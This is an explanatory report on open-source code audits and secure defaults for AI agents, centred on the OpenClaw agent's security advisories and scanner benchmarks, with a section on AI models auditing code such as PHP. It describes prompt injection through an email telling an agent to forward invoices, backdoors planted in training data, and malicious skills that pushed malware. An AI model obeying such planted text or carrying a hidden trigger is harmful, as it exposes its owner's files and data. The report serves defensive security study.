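# Open-source auditing and secure-by-default interfaces as safeguards for AI systems

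## What open-source auditing and secure defaults are meant to do

Open-source auditing and secure-by-default design are two ways to make an AI system safer without retraining its model. In an open-source audit, a developer publishes the source code and outsiders read or scan it for defects. In secure-by-default design, the developer chooses the initial settings, setup screens and approval requests so that a person who changes nothing gets a safe configuration. Both ideas come from general computer security and are decades older than the AI products developers now apply them to.

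Open-source auditing and secure defaults matter for AI because a trained model depends on ordinary programs to feed it text, act on its output and store the results. Those programs can have bugs and insecure settings like any others. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a forum of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, says in its guidance on listing the components of AI products that AI systems "are also software systems", so the ordinary inventory of software parts still applies to them.

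### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is a trained model together with the software, settings and services through which it acts. The inventory in the G7 guidance has separate entries for models, datasets and infrastructure, and for the system as a whole, such as its data flows and software dependencies. Dividing the system into model weights, training data, runtime, configuration and servers is more useful for working out what an audit or a default can cover.

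Take a personal agent as the example. An agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. This one reads its owner's email, drafts replies and can run commands on her laptop. Something can go wrong in each part:

- Model weights are the numbers that training produced, and they determine how the model responds to text. An incoming email contains a sentence telling the reader to forward the last ten invoices to a certain address, and the model complies as though the owner had written it. This is prompt injection: text from an outside source that an AI model wrongly treats as instructions. There may be no faulty line of code to point to.
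- Training data is the material from which the weights came. Someone who planted documents in it could have taught the model to behave differently whenever a particular phrase appears.
- The runtime is the ordinary program around the model. It builds the prompts, runs the tool calls and checks permissions. Suppose it approves any command that begins with a harmless word. An attacker can then tack a destructive command onto a harmless one, and both get through.
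- Configuration is the set of choices under which a particular owner runs the program. The agent has a control page, and this owner's copy accepts connections from the whole internet without a password. The code does exactly what its programmers intended for that setting.
- Servers are the machines on which the system runs. If the model sits in a company's data centre, the text of every email goes there, and the owner has no direct view of what those machines keep or which software they run.

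A single theft can involve several of these parts. The malicious email exploits a weakness in the weights, the runtime executes the command that the model proposes, and the configuration allows this without the owner's approval. Preventing any one of these steps stops the theft. So disabling commands by default limits the damage from a model that is easy to manipulate, even though it doesn't make the model harder to manipulate.

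### Degrees of openness

Source code is open source when its licence lets anyone read, use, change and share it. For most ordinary programs, the source code gives a programmer what she needs to understand and change the program. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, consulted AI developers and researchers and concluded that AI systems need more, because nobody can properly study or modify a trained model from its source code alone.

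In 2024 the Open Source Initiative issued a separate definition of open-source AI. Version 1.0 keeps the familiar freedoms to use, study, modify and share, and lists what a developer must release so that people can exercise them: the model's parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and "data information". Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, including where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, so a hospital could in principle release an open-source model without releasing patient records.

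Many well-known models do not meet this definition. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list Llama, Mixtral and Granite among the systems that do not comply, and Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM among those that do. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the learned numbers, with or without the training data and code. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, remark that what laypeople call open-source AI is usually open-weight AI, and that weights are only the finished artifact, whereas "source" once meant the whole blueprint.

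The developer of a fully open model publishes the training data as well as the weights and code, which is more than the definition requires. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is an example.

A product labeled open source may be open only in part. The personal agent could have an open-source runtime but send every request to a closed model on a company's servers. Its makers could truthfully call it an open-source agent, even though outsiders couldn't inspect the model's weights, its training data, or the software on those servers.

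### The argument for auditing

A code audit is a systematic reading or automated scan of source code to find defects or establish what the code does. The classic case for letting outsiders audit code dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for computers shared by many people. Under one of them, open design, a protection mechanism should rely on the secrecy of keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that the system is good enough for their purposes. Open design does not ensure that anyone will do the reviewing.

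Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote about how volunteers built the Linux operating system, argued in the 1990s that "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". His more formal version of this slogan, from *Release Early, Release Often*, was that given a large enough base of testers and co-developers, somebody will characterise almost every problem quickly, and the fix will be obvious to somebody. Each extra user stresses the program in a different way and brings different tools, which raises the chance that a given bug is easy for at least one person. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, corrected Raymond on one point, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it. Torvalds thought finding it was the harder part.

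Ordinary use is better at exposing bugs that get in people's way than security holes. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that errors which create unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use because normal users don't try improper paths. A thousand people could use an email agent every day without one of them sending it a malicious command, so someone has to look for this kind of defect deliberately.

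Spelled out in full, the argument that publishing code makes an AI system safer needs seven premises:

1. The relevant code is available.
2. Competent people read it.
3. They can recognise the defect when they see it.
4. They report it to someone who can act on it.
5. The maintainers fix it.
6. Users install the fix.
7. The code that people read is the code that runs.

All seven premises have to hold for the same defect. Suppose the code is available and each of the other six premises holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did. Then users are protected from 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of defects. The 90% is made up, but it shows how a series of individually likely steps can fail nearly half the time.

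Advocates of open source have long known that the middle premises are the weak ones. David Wheeler's *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO*, a handbook for programmers, warns that a program attracts few reviewers if it is niche, has a small team or is written in a rarely used language. The same is true if its licence lets people look at the code but reserves most rights to the owner, since few people want to work unpaid on someone else's property. Having many reviewers doesn't help if none of them know what to look for. *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), a blog post on Columbia University's site, likewise says that most programmers, however good, have never had any training in security, and that careful review needs automated analysis tools as well as human reviewers. Reviewers may also fail to report what they find. Wheeler praises those of OpenBSD, an operating system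 with a strong security record, but notes that they did not always tell the original developers about the flaws they fixed, so the same flaw could survive elsewhere.

Wheeler also describes a case in which the process worked. Sometime between 1992 and 1994, Borland deliberately put a back door into its database server, InterBase, which let anyone who knew about it manipulate the data and install programs. The back door had been there for at least six years when Borland published the source code in July 2000. Volunteers working on the code found it that December, and a public advisory followed in January 2001. The case is good evidence for the premises about reading, recognising and reporting, but weaker evidence that publication was necessary, because the back door was also visible in a plain text dump of the finished program, which attackers commonly use to look for flaws. Wheeler thinks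 a newly opened program is often less safe at first, because its flaws are easier to find, but can become much safer over a few years. Later and harder tests of Raymond's claim include Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that remained in public code for two years.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Kroll, Huey and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, made the main early objection in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016). They argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision process is fair. They had in mind decisions such as who wins a visa lottery, whose tax return gets audited and who gets a loan.

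Part of their case is that reading code reveals only a limited amount about how it will behave. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from its source, and the same line can behave differently with a different version of a supporting library. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. "Never sends an email to a stranger" is such a property, so no scanner can judge it correctly for all possible agents. A scanner can do so for restricted classes of programs, especially those written to be checked.

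Machine learning makes the problem worse because models learn their decision rules from data. The source code reveals the learning method but very little about the resulting rule. A reviewer could read every line of the email agent's training code and still not know whether the model will obey the sentence about the invoices. Tan and colleagues say that even with open weights, outside researchers who lack the training data and methods can only observe outputs and cannot verify a developer's safety claims.

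Kroll and colleagues also attacked the premise that the published code is the code that runs. However much an authority discloses, people can still wonder whether it applied the disclosed rule to them. A system that updates itself after every query makes any disclosure obsolete at once. (Apple's Private Cloud Compute is an attempt to prove to users which software a server is running.)

To show that full disclosure isn't necessary, the paper proposes techniques that give assurance without it. With a cryptographic commitment, an agency publishes a sealed digest of its rule before it knows who the applicants are, and an overseer can later check that the rule has not changed. A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a decision followed the committed rule without revealing the rule. This is useful where publishing the rule would do harm, for example by helping tax cheats avoid an audit.

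The objection applies fully to a model's weights, but it is less damaging for an agent's runtime than it sounds. Kroll and colleagues wanted proof that a property holds. An auditor who spots a missing password check doesn't need such proof, because one real defect is worth knowing about whatever else the code contains. Kroll and colleagues also grant that tests are more powerful when testers can see the program's internals, which help them choose the inputs most likely to matter. On their argument, though, we can't conclude that code has no defects just because many people have read it and reported none.

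### The argument for safer defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder's list also includes fail-safe defaults, an early form of the secure default that they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. A system that follows this principle starts from no access and grants access only under stated conditions, which makes mistakes easier to notice. If the email agent runs only commands on an approved list and the programmer forgets a harmless one, the agent refuses it, and the owner notices the same day. If the agent instead runs everything not on a forbidden list, it will run any dangerous command the programmer forgot to list, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

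A system that follows this principle fails closed, meaning that it refuses access when a setting or check is missing. For example, an agent's control page would reject every connection if its configuration had no password. But refusing access is not always safe. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, argues that the principle may no longer be sufficient for cars, planes and connected devices. An email agent that stops working is mostly a nuisance, but an agent that controls machinery may cause more serious problems if it stops.

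The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) turned this older thinking into advice for software makers in April 2023. That October it issued a longer version with two other US agencies and partners including agencies from twelve other countries. CISA (2023) described the update as also covering makers of AI software systems and models. The advice is voluntary, but Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) reported that observers saw it as a step towards making manufacturers liable for vulnerabilities.

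The full text, available as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview*, calls a product secure by default when it resists the most common attacks as delivered, with no extra charge or steps for the user. The product must also warn users that moving away from the safe settings raises the risk. The agencies mainly criticize hardening guides, which tell customers how to make a product safe after they have bought it. These guides are often hard to find, many assume expertise that customers lack, and each customer has to repeat work that the manufacturer could do once by changing the default.

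This argument has fewer premises than the one for auditing:

1. Most users keep the default.
2. The default suits the task.
3. Users do not undo it when it gets in their way.

The agencies recommend secure defaults because customers short of time and expertise leave settings alone, but they offer little data on how many do. These customers also leave unsafe defaults in place, and the agencies complain in their guidance that many manufacturers ship products with security controls off and convenient features on.

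The second and third premises are closely tied. An agent that cannot run commands is very safe but useless to someone who installed it to run them. That person will change the setting within minutes, and may well choose the most permissive option. A permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it, is a compromise, but a user who sees forty of them in a morning may start approving without reading. The agencies recommend repeated warnings, like a car's seat-belt chime, but concede that designers must avoid alert fatigue. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, protection must be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly. A mild default that nearly everyone keeps may therefore protect more people than a strict one that most of them switch off.

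### Defects found, behaviour changed, harm reduced

Evidence about either safeguard can show that someone found defects, such as a flaw in the agent's command check. It can also show that behaviour changed, for example that a larger share of owners now have a password on the control page, or that harm fell, which here would mean fewer stolen emails and hijacked laptops.

Defect counts are the easiest measure to obtain, but also the easiest to misread. The joint guidance warns manufacturers against treating a high number of published vulnerabilities as a bad sign, since it may also reflect active testing. A high number isn't a reliable good sign either, because it doesn't show how many defects remain or whether attackers would ever have used the ones found. In the InterBase case, nobody could tell whether anyone had exploited the back door during those six years, so nobody could say how much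 harm its discovery prevented.

In an invented example, intruders take over 50 of 1,000 email agents in a year, 45 through control pages without passwords and five through one bug in the runtime. Auditors then find 30 bugs, including that one, and every owner installs the fixes. The audit is excellent by any usual standard, but it prevents at most five of the 50 takeovers, and fixing the other 29 bugs would have prevented none that year. If some owners are slow to update, takeovers could rise for a while, because attackers can learn where to look from a public notice of a flaw.

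A change in behaviour is closer to what matters, but it can also mislead. Intruders who find the control page locked may switch to malicious emails. If the new setting is optional, the owners who adopt it may be the careful ones who were never likely victims. To show that harm fell, researchers need to count actual takeovers and make a fair comparison, either with similar owners who did not get the change or with the period before it. The CISA guidance similarly asks manufacturers to measure how their products' security holds up in the field rather than how much effort went into it, and to publish anonymised results that outside researchers can use.

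## OpenClaw's source code under public audit

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It is a useful test of open-source auditing because its runtime's source code and hundreds of notices about flaws in that code are public.

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the agent in November 2025 as a weekend project named Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw two days later (Li, Shu and colleagues, *ASTELD*, 2026). It went viral that week. By 3 March it had more stars (roughly, bookmarks) than any other software project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The project had no security response team in January and February, when most of these early users arrived. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February,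 and the project began moving to a foundation.

The code also changes fast, so an auditor's conclusions about a file can be out of date within weeks. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), contributors had made more than 80,000 commits, or saved changes, by 26 August 2026. That is about 290 a day since the first release.

### From a text message to a command

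*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes OpenClaw's main components. When an owner texts her agent to ask it to tidy a folder on her laptop, for example, a channel adapter receives the message. Each messaging platform has its own adapter, which checks whether the sender is on a list of permitted people. The adapter then passes the message to the central gateway, which authenticates all programs that connect to it and routes messages and commands between them.

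The agent runner, the core of the runtime, assembles a prompt from the message, the earlier conversation and any skills the owner has installed. Skills are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that people download from a marketplace called ClawHub. Their text has the same standing in the prompt as the owner's instructions. The runner sends the prompt to a model, which may run on an outside company's servers, and the model replies with a proposed command.

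That command goes back through the gateway to the local execution process on the laptop, which has broad access to the machine. This process compares the command's text with a list of allowed commands and checks whether the owner has approved it. It then runs the command either in a sandbox or directly on the laptop with full access to her files, depending on the settings.

### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

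Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University classified the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026. The advisories arrived in three waves: 73 by 16 February, 150 more by the end of that month, and 247 from March to mid-April.

| Where the fault lay | Advisories | Share | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% | A connected program could do more than its role allowed |
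| Message channels | 119 | 25.3% | An adapter recognised senders by a name that others could adopt |
| Command policy | 77 | 16.4% | The check read a command differently from the shell that ran it |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% | A file operation could reach outside its intended folder |
| Sandbox boundary | 39 | 8.3% | OpenClaw passed on unsafe sandbox settings without checking them |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% | OpenClaw loaded downloaded content without verifying it |
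| Text given to the model | 11 | 2.3% | Outside text reached the prompt as if it were trusted |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% | Various |

The gateway also had the most serious faults, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. Prompt injection, probably the best-known danger of agents, falls mostly under the category for text given to the model, which is near the bottom of the table. It could still be common in practice, since people file advisories about code that someone can fix.

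Suwansathit and colleagues mainly found that OpenClaw checked trust separately at many points, without a common rule. The clearest example is its adapters for 15 messaging platforms, where each developer decided independently how to recognise a permitted sender. Many used a display name or username, which another person can take over, even though the platform also supplied a permanent account number. The researchers trace thirteen advisories to this mistake and argue that a shared identity check would have prevented all of them.

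This mistake was not obvious, even though the code was public. The developers intended the Telegram adapter to accept senders by username, and an automated test confirmed that it did. The fix reversed the test, which now confirms that the adapter rejects them. Anyone who read the old code would have seen a working feature with a passing test, and would have needed to ask what happens when a username passes to another person.

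The command policy failed for a similar reason. It used a command's text to determine whether the command was safe, but a command's effect depends on how the shell interprets that text. Over three days in February, the maintainers fixed three bypasses as though they were unrelated bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues think the whole approach was at fault, and that OpenClaw needs either a check that works out what the shell would do or a way to run approved commands without a shell.

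Separate checks also allow small faults to combine. In one case, three faults in neighbouring components, none of them critical, together let an attacker without a login run programs on the owner's machine. Each component relied on an assumption about the others that was reasonable in ordinary use, and no single check covered the whole request. The researchers recommend that every request carry a record of its origin and be checked against a single policy each time it passes between components.

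A later audit suggests that this problem has become less severe but has not gone away. The security firm Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw using AI tools and human review and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, according to ClawBeat's September summary, *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Two were rated high severity and none critical, and the maintainers fixed all the actionable ones in two releases. Recurring causes included permissions that were lost over the steps of a long request, and differences between what OpenClaw had checked and what it then did.

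### How a scanner reads an agent's code

Suwansathit and colleagues classified flaws that others had already found. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, tested whether an automated scan could have flagged such flaws. They used static analysis, which checks source code without running it, and named their set of rules ClawAudit.

ClawAudit includes rules for two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep breaks code down into its grammatical structure and searches for parts that match a template. CodeQL turns the code into a database of facts, such as which function calls which, and runs queries on it. One ClawAudit rule, for example, flags code that builds a file path from what looks like outside input if the surrounding function never checks that the path stays inside the permitted folder.

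The scanner can't determine whether the input comes from outside. It matches the variable's name, so a name like "userpath" triggers the rule even if only the owner can set the value. It also has to recognise the safety check by name. If a developer has put the check in a separate helper function, a scanner that examines only the immediately surrounding code reports it as missing. CodeQL handles this better than Semgrep because its queries can detect a call to such a helper elsewhere in the same function. For authorisation bypasses, the most common type of flaw in the benchmark, the ClawAudit rules found 81% with CodeQL and 58% with Semgrep.

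These scanners' standard rules do poorly on OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the rules were written for conventional web applications, which don't load skills, write to an agent's memory or assemble prompts. CodeQL also has queries that trace data through a whole program, but OpenClaw seems too large and tangled for many of them. On the full code, 21 of its 104 standard security queries failed to finish within four hours each.

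The researchers decided what to look for by drawing a diagram of OpenClaw's data flows and marking where untrusted data turns into a privileged action. This gave them five categories: prompt handling, tool and skill execution, isolation, network communication, and authorisation. They wrote 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries, nearly all within these categories, and modelled each rule and query on at least one real advisory.

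### What ClawAudit detected

The benchmark began with all 602 advisories that OpenClaw published from 31 January to 15 May 2026. Zhang and colleagues dropped 130 because they couldn't recover the commit that fixed the flaw. They dropped another 26 because the fix changed only files such as documentation and configuration, and no JavaScript or TypeScript, the languages of the runtime. For each of the remaining 446, they downloaded the affected files as they were just before the fix.

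They wrote their rules using only the 229 advisories from before 1 April. They collected the other 217 after the rules were final and scanned them once. They measured recall, the share of known flaws that a scanner detects.

| Scanner | Recall on the earlier 229 | Recall on the later 217 |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, standard rules | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL, standard queries | 12.2% | 13.8% |
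| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 79.0% | 75.1% |

The ClawAudit rules had nearly the same recall on the later advisories as on the earlier ones they came from, so they were not simply overfitted to those cases. They worked best on flaws with a recognisable code pattern. They found 13 of the 15 flaws in which a file link could lead the program to the wrong place, while standard Semgrep found none. They did worse on incomplete lists of forbidden items, finding at most half.

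The way the researchers counted detections has a problem, though. An advisory counted as detected if the scanner raised any alert in a file that the fix had changed, even if the alert concerned something else. The downloaded snapshots contained only those files, so every alert counted. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because fixes often restructure the code, which makes line-by-line matching unreliable. They acknowledge that it can overcount detections, and that it can miss one when the true cause is in a file that the fix didn't change.

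The overcounting could be large. On OpenClaw's full code, Semgrep with ClawAudit raised about one alert for every five files. If one file in five contains an alert by chance and a fix touches three files, the scanner would be credited with finding the flaw about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 49%) without detecting it. The real figure could be higher or lower, since alerts cluster in some files and fixes vary in how many files they touch.

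The standard CodeQL queries raised 216 alerts on the full code, excluding queries that never finished. With ClawAudit added, CodeQL raised 3,756. Alerts rose about 17-fold while recall rose about fivefold, so some of the extra recall may just reflect the extra alerts. Testing on later advisories doesn't rule this out, because a rule that raised an alert in every file would score 100% on both sets.

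The wide differences between types of flaw suggest that the rules detect something real, since chance alone would not explain why they flag misleading file links so much more often than incomplete lists. Scanning the same files after the fix would be a simple further test, because any alert that remained was probably about something else. The benchmark has no repaired or harmless files for comparison, which Zhang and colleagues list among its limitations.

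### The cost of 12% precision

Zhang and colleagues scanned OpenClaw's code as of 5 June 2026, which had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files, to estimate each scanner's precision, the share of its alerts that are real defects. Outside test files, Semgrep with ClawAudit raised 3,473 alerts, slightly fewer than CodeQL. One reviewer examined 25 alerts from each scanner and judged three from each to be real, a precision of 12%. An alert counted as real if the code matched the pattern the rule describes, which doesn't show that an attacker could exploit it.

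At this rate, a reviewer reads about eight alerts to find one real one. If each alert takes ten minutes (an invented but fairly generous pace), each real finding takes about 83 minutes. Reviewing the whole Semgrep list would take about 580 hours, or more than 14 weeks of full-time work, and would turn up about 420 real findings. The reviewer would spend around 510 of those hours on false alarms. By the end of the review, contributors would have made tens of thousands of further changes.

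Fifty alerts is a small sample. If it were a simple random one, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%, or one real finding in every four to 18 alerts. The rate for the full list is probably below 12%, because the researchers spread their sample across the rules, while some very broad rules account for a large number of the alerts. The broadest produced no real findings in the sample, and all six real findings came from six narrow rules. A maintainer with limited time should therefore start with the narrow rules, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, and leave the broad ones until another tool has filtered their output.

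### Beyond the reach of the source

Zhang and colleagues say their categories leave out failures that arise only when the program runs, failures that depend on the model's judgement, and anything in the model's weights or the surrounding deployment. For instance, someone usually has to run OpenClaw under heavy use to find out whether it slows to a halt.

Some flaws are hard to find even though they are in the source. A reviewer can't tell that a list of forbidden addresses is missing one without knowing what the list was supposed to contain, and the code doesn't record that. A function that returns a document without checking who owns it is similarly hard to recognize as flawed when nothing in the code indicates that ownership matters.

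Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied security problems in everyday use of OpenClaw in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*. They analysed 180 GitHub issues that described concrete security concerns, 137 of which the project had closed, and 162 relevant Reddit posts. These reports came from users and developers, and the researchers did not confirm that attackers could exploit each problem. They conclude that the problems are not only isolated programming errors, but often come from how the parts work together.

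In one example, a user asks OpenClaw to find out why a project on her computer isn't working. The agent sensibly searches the configuration files, but some of them contain passwords, which end up in the prompt and then in the agent's reply. Every component may be doing what its programmers intended, so a scanner looking for a faulty line of code would probably miss the problem. An auditor could still criticize the design and argue that OpenClaw should hide secrets before they reach the model.

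An audit of OpenClaw's own code also can't identify malicious skills, though it can show that OpenClaw loads skills without verifying them. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill that posed as a finance tool and said users first had to install a helper program, which was malware. OpenClaw loaded the text, and the model passed the advice on to users. Li and colleagues report that the first audit of ClawHub found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and that the number of malicious skills found later reached 1,184.

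OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, has a new sandbox for untrusted code that is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). Even a careful audit of the sandbox's code does not protect owners who never turn it on.

### Public scrutiny or poor code

OpenClaw's defenders say its hundreds of advisories show that public scrutiny works, because outsiders read the code, reported the flaws they found and got them fixed. Critics see the same advisories as evidence that the code was poor.

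Steinberger writes on the OpenClaw blog that "being open is why we got safer quickly, in public". According to his figures on the workload, the project received 1,309 reports from 10 January to 30 April 2026, nearly 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports submitted as critical, only 14 led to an advisory. That 13% rate is close to the accuracy of ClawAudit's alerts and well below the 41% rate for all reports. Steinberger says a typical invalid report objected that the agent can run commands, which is its intended function.

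The maintainers decide which reports are valid, so the count also depends on their criteria. Under OpenClaw's *Incident response* guide, they compare each report with a written scope and decide whether it is a security issue or a suggestion for hardening. That scope assumes one trusted person per agent. If two people share an agent and one misuses the other's files, the maintainers regard this as expected behaviour, though a critic might count it as a flaw.

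The number of advisories reflects how hard people looked for flaws as well as how many flaws the code had. In February the security company AISLE said that its AI system had found the flaws described in 15 of the first 73 advisories in a couple of weeks, and that very few people had been auditing the code before that.

Still, greater attention can't explain why the flaws were there. Several were basic omissions. OpenClaw passed on sandbox settings without validating them, and the fix added 691 lines and removed six, which suggests there was hardly any protection to repair. The confusion over usernames recurred in adapter after adapter, although the platforms documented which identifiers were permanent. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the developers could have done it correctly from the start but either chose convenience or did not think the threat through.

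The pace of publication gives some support to both sides. OpenClaw published about 12 advisories a day in late February and about five a day from March to mid-April. The rate was a little over four a day between the end of April and 15 May, based on Steinberger's total for the first date and the 602 that Zhang and colleagues counted by the second. The three counts may not follow exactly the same rules. The rate fell by more than half after the peak, as expected if reviewers were clearing a backlog, but then roughly levelled off. Steinberger says that incoming reports have dropped significantly, which is compatible with a steady rate of publication if most of the drop was in invalid reports.

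The two explanations are compatible. Probably OpenClaw had many avoidable flaws and publishing the code helped people find them. It is much less clear whether users ended up safer than they would have been with a closed agent, though several kinds of data would help answer that.

One measure is the time between a private report and a release with the fix. If fixes take days, public scrutiny closes holes faster than most attackers can use them, but the case for openness is much weaker if they take months. Another measure is how quickly owners update, since a published advisory exposes those who delay.

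It would also help to know how old the flaws are, which anyone could work out from the public record of when each faulty line entered the code. If most of the flaws disclosed in May date from January, reviewers are steadily working through a backlog of old flaws, but if most are a few weeks old, contributors are adding flaws about as fast as others remove them.

It would also be useful to know how much independent audits overlap, because the overlap helps estimate how many flaws remain. If two teams each find 30 flaws and 25 are the same, there are probably few left of the kind they can detect, whereas an overlap of three suggests hundreds. The standard estimate of the total number of flaws multiplies the two teams' counts and divides by the overlap. The ClawAudit benchmark offers a rough check of this method, because its number of flaws is known. On the later advisories, standard Semgrep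 detected 47 and standard CodeQL 30, with nine in common, which gives an estimate of 157, compared with a true number of 217. Such estimates tend to be too low when both auditors are good at finding the same flaws.

The most informative comparison would be between OpenClaw and a closed agent with similar features. The same auditors would spend equal time on each, with confidential access to the closed agent's source, and count the flaws they found in each by severity. Comparing published advisories wouldn't work, because the maker of a closed product can fix a flaw without telling anyone.

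## AI models as auditors of open code, from Heartbleed to PHP2Shell

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. A programmer added it by accident in 2011, and nobody reported it until 2014. It is the standard counterexample to Raymond's slogan that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL's heartbeat feature, which let two computers check that their connection was still alive. One computer sent a short message and stated its length, and the other sent the same message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive nearly 64,000 bytes of whatever was next to the message in the server's memory. Sometimes that included passwords or the server's private key.

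In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, danah boyd (2016) uses Heartbleed to argue that publishing complex code does very little for accountability. She says that thousands of excellent computer scientists worked with OpenSSL regularly and none of them saw the problem. But most of them were presumably using the library without opening the file that handled heartbeats. When people looked closely in 2014, a Google engineer and a team at the security firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently at about the same time. Heartbleed is therefore stronger evidence that few people read public code than that readers can't recognise its flaws.

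### Testing Raymond's claim

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested the claim statistically in *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009). They counted how many developers had changed each file of the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 and compared the counts with the kernel's known vulnerabilities. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files that fewer had changed. In a 2010 follow-up, they added the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to have a vulnerability.

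These studies undermine the idea that a file is safe because many people work on it, but they don't refute Raymond. He was writing about people who test and debug, while Meneely and Williams counted people who changed a file. Files that many developers change also tend to be large and to do risky work, and researchers probably search them harder, so more of their flaws become known. Measuring the effect of reading itself would require assigning extra reviewers to randomly chosen files. Human reviewers were always too scarce for that, but AI models make close reading much cheaper.

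### How a model audits a codebase

In an AI audit, the model usually works as an agent that can read the source code and run the program. If the target were the version of OpenSSL with the Heartbleed bug, the model would read the heartbeat code and might hypothesize that the code never compares a message's stated length with its real length. It would then write a small program that sends a one-byte message with a false length, and run it against a test server.

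Auditors often compile the test server with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop a program when it touches memory it shouldn't. If the server stops, the model has found a reproducible flaw and can draft a report and a fix. If the server keeps running, the model revises the hypothesis or moves on to other code.

The main difference from the static scans of OpenClaw is that the model tries to reproduce the flaw, which lets it discard many of its own false alarms before anyone sees them. In the OpenClaw scans, a person had to judge every alert, and only 12% were real. But a flaw that the model fails to reproduce may still be dangerous, because the test machine may have the wrong settings or the attack may need several steps that the model did not try.

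Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and models may not have improved equally at both. Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability when it restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

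Improvement in finding vulnerabilities is harder to measure than improvement in exploiting them. Running an exploit on a test machine shows whether it works, but a long list of discoveries, like OpenClaw's advisories, may partly reflect how hard people looked.

### A flaw that PHP's developers had already seen

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs on the servers behind roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in.

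The first flaw involves PHP's limit on how much memory a single request may use. PHP aborts any request that reaches the limit. If this happens at the wrong moment, PHP leaves half-finished internal data behind and later treats it as valid. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), an attacker could trigger this on one type of server before any of the website's own code ran, and researchers had shown a full takeover under default settings. In the second flaw, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request, and a later request can then use that memory.

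*php2shell*, an account by Calif, the security firm whose researchers reported the memory problem in 2026, traces it back 22 years. Stefan Esser, who now works at Calif, found the first remotely exploitable flaw of this kind in 2004. In 2020 a user reported that very long variables could exhaust PHP's memory and leave temporary files behind, but little came of the report.

In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external audit in years. While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem. The security team suspected that an attack was possible but found no concrete way to carry one out. It also disliked every available fix, since each would break existing programs, create new ways to crash a server or require changes to many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus, and work stalled repeatedly over months,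 a delay the PHP Foundation calls "a structural failure".

Calif began its audit on 30 July 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software. Its researchers did not expect to find anything critical, because other labs had already audited PHP extensively with AI. The Foundation had arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in the year. But within days, questions based on Esser's old findings led the researchers to a way to exploit the memory problem, and they reported it on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the cloud security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) says the researchers' audits used models from OpenAI and Google.

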